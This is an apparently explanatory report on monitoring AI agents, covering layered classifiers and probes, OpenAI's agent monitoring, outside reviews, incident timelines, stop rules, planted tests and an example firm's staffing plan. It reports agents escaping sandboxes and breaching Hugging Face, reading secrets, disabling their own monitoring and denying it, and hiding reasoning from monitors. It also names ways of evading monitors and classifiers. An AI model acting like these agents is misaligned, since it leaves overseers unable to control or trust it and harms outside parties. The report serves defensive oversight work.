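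The first generation of classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checked a model's inputs and outputs separately, so attackers could get past them by setting up a code in their request, such as "food flavourings" for chemicals. A classifier that read both together was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller one with a probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe therefore needs almost no extra compute.

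| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Traffic reaching the expensive classifier | Serious flaws found per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | All | 18.7 |
| One classifier for both sides | 150 | All | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first | 27.8 | About 10% | 8.8 |
| Probe first | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 5.1 |

In the third design, the small classifier costs about a third as much per case as the large one, but it reads every case, while the large one reads a tenth of them. The ratio of their total costs is therefore 0.33 to 0.10, so the small classifier accounts for 77% of the spending. Once selection works well, choosing cases better saves little more, and only a cheaper first layer, which the probe provided, makes a real difference.

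Selection didn't visibly weaken the defence here, unlike in the Purdue test. But the last three figures in the right-hand column are based on only two, five and one flaws, so the differences between them mean little. Cunningham and colleagues also report that expert attackers outside the main test found ways to jailbreak the third design across many questions.

The example firm can't simply copy this. A probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, and a firm that rents its model over the internet doesn't have that access. The classifiers' task is also easier than the firm's. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but whether a refund or a file deletion is harmful depends on what the user wanted and what the agent was allowed to do.

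### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

A developer that runs its own models can also use probes on agents, but OpenAI began with a more expensive method. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as it stood in March. GPT-5.4 Thinking read the full record of each session by the company's internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It assigned each suspicious case a category and a severity and passed it on to people. It read tens of millions of runs in five months. Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, though 0.1% of ten million runs would still be 10,000.

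About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No conversation in real use triggered the highest level. The moderate alerts came to six or seven a day, or at most one for every 10,000 runs, few enough that OpenAI's staff could give each case proper attention. At the Purdue system's false-alarm rate, ten million harmless runs would have produced 590,000 false alarms.

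The small number could mean that the reviewer model is very accurate, or that it misses a lot. OpenAI said publicly that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, but employees can report only what they notice. According to Tarre, the company also conceded that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

The larger gap was in which runs counted as traffic. The 99.9% figure covered coding agents, and OpenAI later wrote that its monitoring had historically concentrated on these rather than on research workloads. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test, which is a research workload. A firm can review nearly all runs of one kind and still miss its worst incident if that incident happens in a kind of run it doesn't monitor.

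An outside estimate was also well below 99.9%. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot review of the monitoring system. They estimated that it could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the internal work of agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor, and two settings that could switch it off for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't checked the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the findings describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was about to expand it. This estimate and the 99.9% figure may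 both be right, because they describe different traffic at different times.

After the break-in, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model is connected to tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that by October the monitoring covered all reinforcement learning (training by reward) runs of OpenAI's most advanced models, all evaluations of those models and all internal use of Codex. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. As in its earlier replays, OpenAI already knew what the system had to find.

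NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's layers of review. Probes run first and are set to flag too much rather than too little. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent goes through the rest of the record, reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence before people get involved. The advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, so OpenAI still runs the more compute-intensive check on all of its riskiest work.

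OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes didn't flag. This costs little and addresses the main weakness of a layered system, which is that nobody looks at what the first layer lets through. Suppose the example firm's rules select 1,000 runs a day, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. A random 5% of the other 9,000 adds 450 runs to read, and would include a missed harmful run about once every ten days. That is slow, but if the rules never select library upgrades, the firm might not discover that gap without the sample until somebody complained.

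## Running continuous verification from day to day

A random sample may show that a firm's rules never select library upgrades, but someone still has to change the rules, and someone must be able to stop an agent that is already doing damage. The firm therefore needs an inventory of its agents, an owner and an identity for each, a single path to the tools, and a measured coverage figure. It also needs a time limit for stopping an agent after an alert, people with the authority to stop it, and a rule for what happens when a checker fails.

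### An inventory with owners and identities

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, advises firms to list every agent with its owner, its access and the model it runs on. Such lists go out of date when an employee starts an agent for a quick job and leaves it running. OpenAI had a similar problem after the Hugging Face break-in. All work with the family of models responsible had apparently stopped by 23 July 2026, but OpenAI then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. An ordinary firm is most likely to notice a missing agent through an active credential that matches no entry on the list.

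An agent's owner is the person who can tell whether an alert about it makes sense. Ownership tends to lapse when that person changes jobs, and the firm finds out when teams pass an alert back and forth. One remedy is to have the agent's permissions expire every three months unless the owner renews them.

If forty agents share one account, the tools' logs can't show which of them made a payment. Blocking the account also stops all forty, so responders will hesitate to do it. An account in use on several machines at once is a good sign that agents are sharing it.

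### One path to the tools, and a figure for coverage

Routes around the gateway usually appear for innocent reasons, such as a developer saving a payment password while testing. Besides matching the tools' logs against the gateway's, the firm can look for these routes by trying to reach each tool from the agent's environment without going through the gateway, and every attempt should fail.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA on 16 October 2026, recommends a monitored gateway for any network access that agents need. It tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A forgotten password is therefore a likely way for an agent to get around an obstacle.

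To calculate coverage, a firm needs a total count of actions from a source other than the monitor. Suppose the example firm's gateway logs 80,000 actions in a day and the tools' own logs show 81,600. Coverage is then 98%. A monitor that counted only the actions it received would report 100% every day, even if half the agents bypassed it. The firm should also calculate coverage for each agent and tool, because the missing 1,600 actions may all come from one agent.

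Even a well-resourced developer can get this figure wrong. METR and Redwood's outside review of OpenAI's monitoring system found that about 10% of the internal Codex traffic the system was meant to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The system didn't review the points where an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more.

### What an agent can do before anyone stops it

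An agent that makes 10 calls a minute completes 300 calls in the half hour before a review. If a person then needs 15 minutes to read the alert and stop the agent, the total rises to 450. The total is the agent's call rate multiplied by the time from the first harmful action to the stop.

The example firm's runs are much shorter. Eight actions at that pace take 48 seconds, so a review half an hour later comes too late to stop that run. It can still prompt somebody to undo the damage, and it can stop later runs with the same fault, about 310 of which start in 45 minutes.

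A check can therefore come after the action if the firm has longer than the delay to undo it. Otherwise, the check has to come first. The table applies this rule to a delay of 45 minutes.

| Action | How to undo it | Time available | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file with stored earlier versions | Restore the old version | Months | Afterwards |
| Delete a file that stays recoverable for 30 days | Restore the file | 30 days | Afterwards |
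| Add a payment to the evening batch | Cancel it | Until the batch leaves | Afterwards, except near the deadline |
| Pay immediately | Ask the recipient to return the money | None to rely on | Beforehand |
| Email someone outside the firm | Apologise | None | Beforehand |
| Read a password | Replace the password | Until somebody uses it | Beforehand |
| Export the customer database | Nothing works | None | Beforehand |
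| Delete backups or old versions | Nothing works | None | Beforehand |

The last row protects the first two, which rely on those backups and old versions.

The number of actions matters too. Restoring 450 edited files may take one command, while cancelling 450 orders with different suppliers could take a week. For actions that are slow to undo in bulk, the firm needs to limit how many an agent can take before someone checks them.

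A firm can also create time to undo an action by adding a delay. If the mail server holds outgoing messages for an hour, a reviewer that needs 45 minutes has time to object. A supplier probably won't notice the delay, but a customer waiting in a support chat will. The firm can instead make the check faster. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that lower latency would make OpenAI's monitor of coding agents more useful for security, and could eventually allow it to check actions before agents take them.

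### The warnings before the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble at least three times before then.

| Date | What staff noticed | Response | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | None that OpenAI reports | 46 |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network for open connections | Staff traced it to a security test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it | 14 |
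| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of the package service, which had broken down | Staff took the service offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed security tests on 7 July | 6 |

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the first two episodes as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, saying the company "knew" in late May. One team knew, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't in early July, and even an early alert is of little use if it never reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

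Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since other agents could have found the later flaw. But the three episodes together were much more alarming than any one of them, and one person who had seen all three might well have kept the tests closed on 7 July.

The response on 19 July was better but still slow. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI's timeline shows that in between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine running their environment and created an administrator account. At 10 calls a minute, one agent could have made 3,340 calls in that time.

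Outsiders affected by an agent's actions can wait far longer to hear about them. An OpenAI agent gained access to the Australian government's Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. TechRadar adds that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. The two delays have different causes, because Anthropic couldn't have told the police about a message it hadn't discovered. Containment can be quick by comparison, as when the UK's AI Security Institute contained a test incident within an hour.

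A firm should therefore measure separately how long it takes to notice an action, to stop the agent and to tell the people affected. The law sets few deadlines for telling them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But as The Next Web points out, this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the work in July.

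### Who may stop an agent, and when

On 27 June, the on-call team had to judge whether the evidence justified stopping a test. The evidence needed is often weaker than people assume. Let C be the loss from pausing an agent and H the harm a pause would prevent if the alert is real. Pausing is worthwhile when the probability that the alert is real exceeds C/H.

If a pause costs €500 in lost work and the agent might leak data worth €50,000, the threshold is 1%. About one in 82 of the example firm's alerts under tuned selection was real, or 1.2%, so even these would justify a pause. If a pause costs €5 and the agent might wrongly refund €40, the threshold is 12.5%, and the same alert wouldn't justify one. Staff can't do this calculation when an alert arrives in the middle of the night, so the firm has to set the threshold for each kind of agent in advance.

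OpenAI's new procedure follows the same logic for serious alerts. In its August report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It also promised to define who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

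OpenAI had made parts of this faster by the time it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on 29 October 2026. NDTV Profit reports that high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes and that some critical ones pause the workload automatically. For the most sensitive work, the system also compares an agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence before alerting a person.

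A real case had tested the system in September, when a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an isolated environment. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Eighteen minutes is a large improvement on July, although the July figure measures the time to the first stop and the September figure only the time to the start of a review.

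False alarms still limit how widely OpenAI can use such alerts. Only alerts from its frontier training can page someone at night. OpenAI says that alerts from most other internal work reach people only in office hours, and that paging is off for internal Codex traffic. In October, OpenAI was still developing the automatic pause that takes effect if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

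If staff answer alerts only from nine to five on weekdays, an alert that arrives at a random time waits about 15 hours on average. One that arrives just after five on a Friday waits 64 hours, during which an agent making 10 calls a minute could make 38,400 calls.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, extends monitoring to all internal deployments where models use tools. OpenAI also keeps frontier training off the live internet and continually tries to break its own containment.

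Customers get less review from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI monitors some outside use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own staff. The system can pause the conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. A firm that rents a model therefore needs its own staff to read those alerts.

### When the checker fails

A gateway or reviewer that stops working can let every action through (failing open) or block every action (failing closed). The table of reversible actions gives a reasonable way to choose. The gateway can let file edits through, record them and queue them for review, but it should block payments, outgoing mail and exports until checking resumes.

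This would disrupt the example firm little. In a 20-minute outage, its agents would attempt about 1,100 actions, but only about seven runs would involve a payment, so about seven customers would wait 20 minutes for a refund. If everything failed open instead, anyone who could crash the checker could bypass it.

That includes the agents. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied doing so. The secrets that agents read on 19 July also included credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. Interference with a monitor should therefore be enough to trigger a stop. The guidance from NIST and its partners calls for shutdown policies that cover outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident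 practices*.

A failed monitor is hard to notice because a working monitor also produces no alerts when nothing is wrong. The firm can send the monitor an obviously harmful test action every ten minutes and treat a missing alert as an outage. After an incident, the firm should repeat this test and also test the logs and the stop switch before restarting agents.

A monitor can also lose its value while it appears to work. If a developer lowers a model's training reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed this. When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI therefore keeps the example in training and leaves its reward unchanged. This protects the monitor, but training may keep rewarding the misconduct until somebody fixes the task. Anyone who uses audit findings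 as training penalties faces the same trade-off.

### Testing the checkers with planted cases

A firm can find out how much a checker misses by inserting harmful runs of its own and counting how many the checker flags. The firm has to simulate the harm, for example with a forged invoice from a fictional supplier and a payment account that holds no money. The planted runs should enter at the start of the process, so that they also test the rules that select actions for review. The reviewers shouldn't know which runs are planted.

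Suppose the example firm plants 200 such runs over two months.

| Kind of harm | Planted | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked credentials | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| Mass deletion | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Mail to the wrong recipient | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| Forged invoice | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 85% |

The 85% total depends on the mix that the firm chose to plant. If forged invoices cause half of its real harm and the other three types cause a sixth each, the expected detection rate is 0.5 × 60% + (98% + 96% + 86%) / 6, or about 77%. The invoice rate is also uncertain, since detecting 30 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 72%.

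The firm has to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs. Say the checker reads 2,000 randomly chosen runs and flags 24, and reviewers find that two of those are harmful. The other 22 are false alarms among about 1,998 harmless runs, a rate of 1.1%, or about 110 false alarms a day at 10,000 runs a day. If 10 runs a day are harmful and the checker detects 77% of them, about one alert in 15 would be real. The firm can't work out that ratio from planted cases alone, because it chooses how many to plant.

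The share of harmful runs a firm catches depends on its monitoring coverage and its staff as well as on the reviewer model. If monitoring covers 98% of runs, the reviewer model flags 77% of the harmful ones, and staff correctly uphold 90% of those flags, the firm catches about 68% of harmful runs. The firm can measure each of these rates, and the time until somebody stops the agent, by planting test cases. Some should run at night and at weekends, when the results are likely to be worse.

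Canaries are another kind of test, and they work continuously. A canary is a decoy, such as a password that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of trouble. The US guidance suggests canaries for detecting agents outside their permitted area, and OpenAI has added similar tripwires. These decoys produce few false alarms, but they can't catch an agent that never touches them, and a capable agent may recognise them.

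Planted cases have a related weakness, because people design them around harms they have already imagined. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but hasn't published detection rates. It reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, though it had tuned the instructions for Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and with audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short.

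### What public guidance covers

The US guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting. It calls AI "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to firms that only use them.

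NIST, NSA and CISA recommend other measures besides the gateway: limiting each agent to the access its task requires, giving it written limits, building ways to stop it quickly and holding drills. They also want organisations to define near-misses, meaning events that could foreseeably have become incidents. By that definition, the network scan of 27 June would have been at least a near-miss. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before anyone starts or resumes a run.

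The guidance fits the example firm less well. It defines a control incident as significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If an agent leaks credentials because of hidden text in a contract, it has followed an attacker's instructions, so the leak doesn't count. The firm should use a wider definition, because it will have to stop the agent and replace the credentials whoever gave the instructions. A TechRadar article also objects that the guidance lists monitoring of the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens that a firm's agents use to act. Its author sells security services, but the objection is fair, since those accounts are often the only part of a rented agent that the firm controls.

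NIST also plans to update its general incident response guide to address AI. Participants at the workshop behind that plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

Srikumar and Nguyen argued more broadly in July that regulators assume agents can be monitored in real time, but the capacity to do so isn't yet mature enough for the number and complexity of agents in use. Recording every step of a bank's agents would be impractically expensive, they write, and several companies hold parts of the record without sharing them. They cite a Meta agent that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. The monitoring task is also growing, because the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

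Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions on agents work only against failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest. They are responding to people who think firms should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. The events at OpenAI support their argument, since agents escaped through flaws that nobody there knew about.

OpenAI's progress since July weakens their claim a little, because it shows a developer can monitor its own agents on a very large scale. But OpenAI has access to its models' internals, and false alarms still prevent it from paging staff at night for most of its work. Recording also looks like a less serious problem than they suggest for a firm like the one in the example, which will run short of staff time long before storage.

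### A daily plan for the example firm

Suppose the firm's 80,000 actions a day include 500 payments, 3,000 emails to outsiders, and a total of 20 exports, permanent deletions and permission changes. Suppose also that the gateway's fixed rules refuse another 100 calls. Every action passes those rules and goes into the record. The firm could then divide the work like this.

| Treatment | Actions a day | Which actions |
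|---|---|---|
| Blocked by a rule | 100 | Unknown web addresses, tools outside the agent's task, calls that no rule covers |
| Approved by a person beforehand | 50 | The 20 exports, deletions and permission changes, and 30 payments above €100 |
| Reviewed by a model beforehand | 3,450 | The other 470 payments, and 2,980 emails |
| Reviewed by a model afterwards | 20,000 | File edits and other reversible actions that rules select as risky |
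| Only recorded | 56,400 | Mostly reading and searching |

The other 20 emails go only to addresses on a fixed list of the firm's accountants and lawyers, so a rule is enough to check them, and they count among the recorded actions. The firm also draws 400 whole runs at random, about 3,200 actions, from everything its agents did that day. A reviewer model reads all 400, and people read 25 of them to see what the model misses. The sample would include a harmful run about every two or three days.

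The plan uses about as many model reviews per run as tuned selection did in the Purdue test. With a second, more careful check of each flag, the firm can expect about 30 false alarms a day from the later reviews and the sample. It also plants five harmful cases a day, so it has 200 results after 40 days.

| Staff work per day | Cases | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 50 | 4 | 200 |
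| Harmless calls that the model stopped | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Alerts, including about 7 real and 4 planted | 41 | 10 | 410 |
| Runs read in full | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| Total | | | 916 |

Two people have 960 minutes between them, which is just enough for the routine work. But ten minutes is only enough to recognise a real case. If each of the seven real cases needs another hour of investigation, the firm has to employ a third person.

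Of the ten harmful runs a day, the firm expects nine to involve payments or outgoing mail. Claude Code's reviewer model missed 17% of real dangerous actions. If the firm's reviewer missed the same share of these nine runs, it would stop seven or eight of them before the harm occurred. A forged invoice is harder to recognise than a reckless command, so the firm should plan on stopping fewer until it has measured its own miss rate with planted cases.

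During working hours, someone opens each alert within ten minutes, and the gateway pauses the agent after 30 minutes unless that person has cleared the alert. At night, payments and any actions that need a person's approval wait in a queue until morning. Three events immediately pause the agents concerned: the use of a decoy password, an attempt to change the logs, and the loss of a monitor's test signal. Each agent's owner can extend a pause, but only the head of operations can end one that followed a critical alert.
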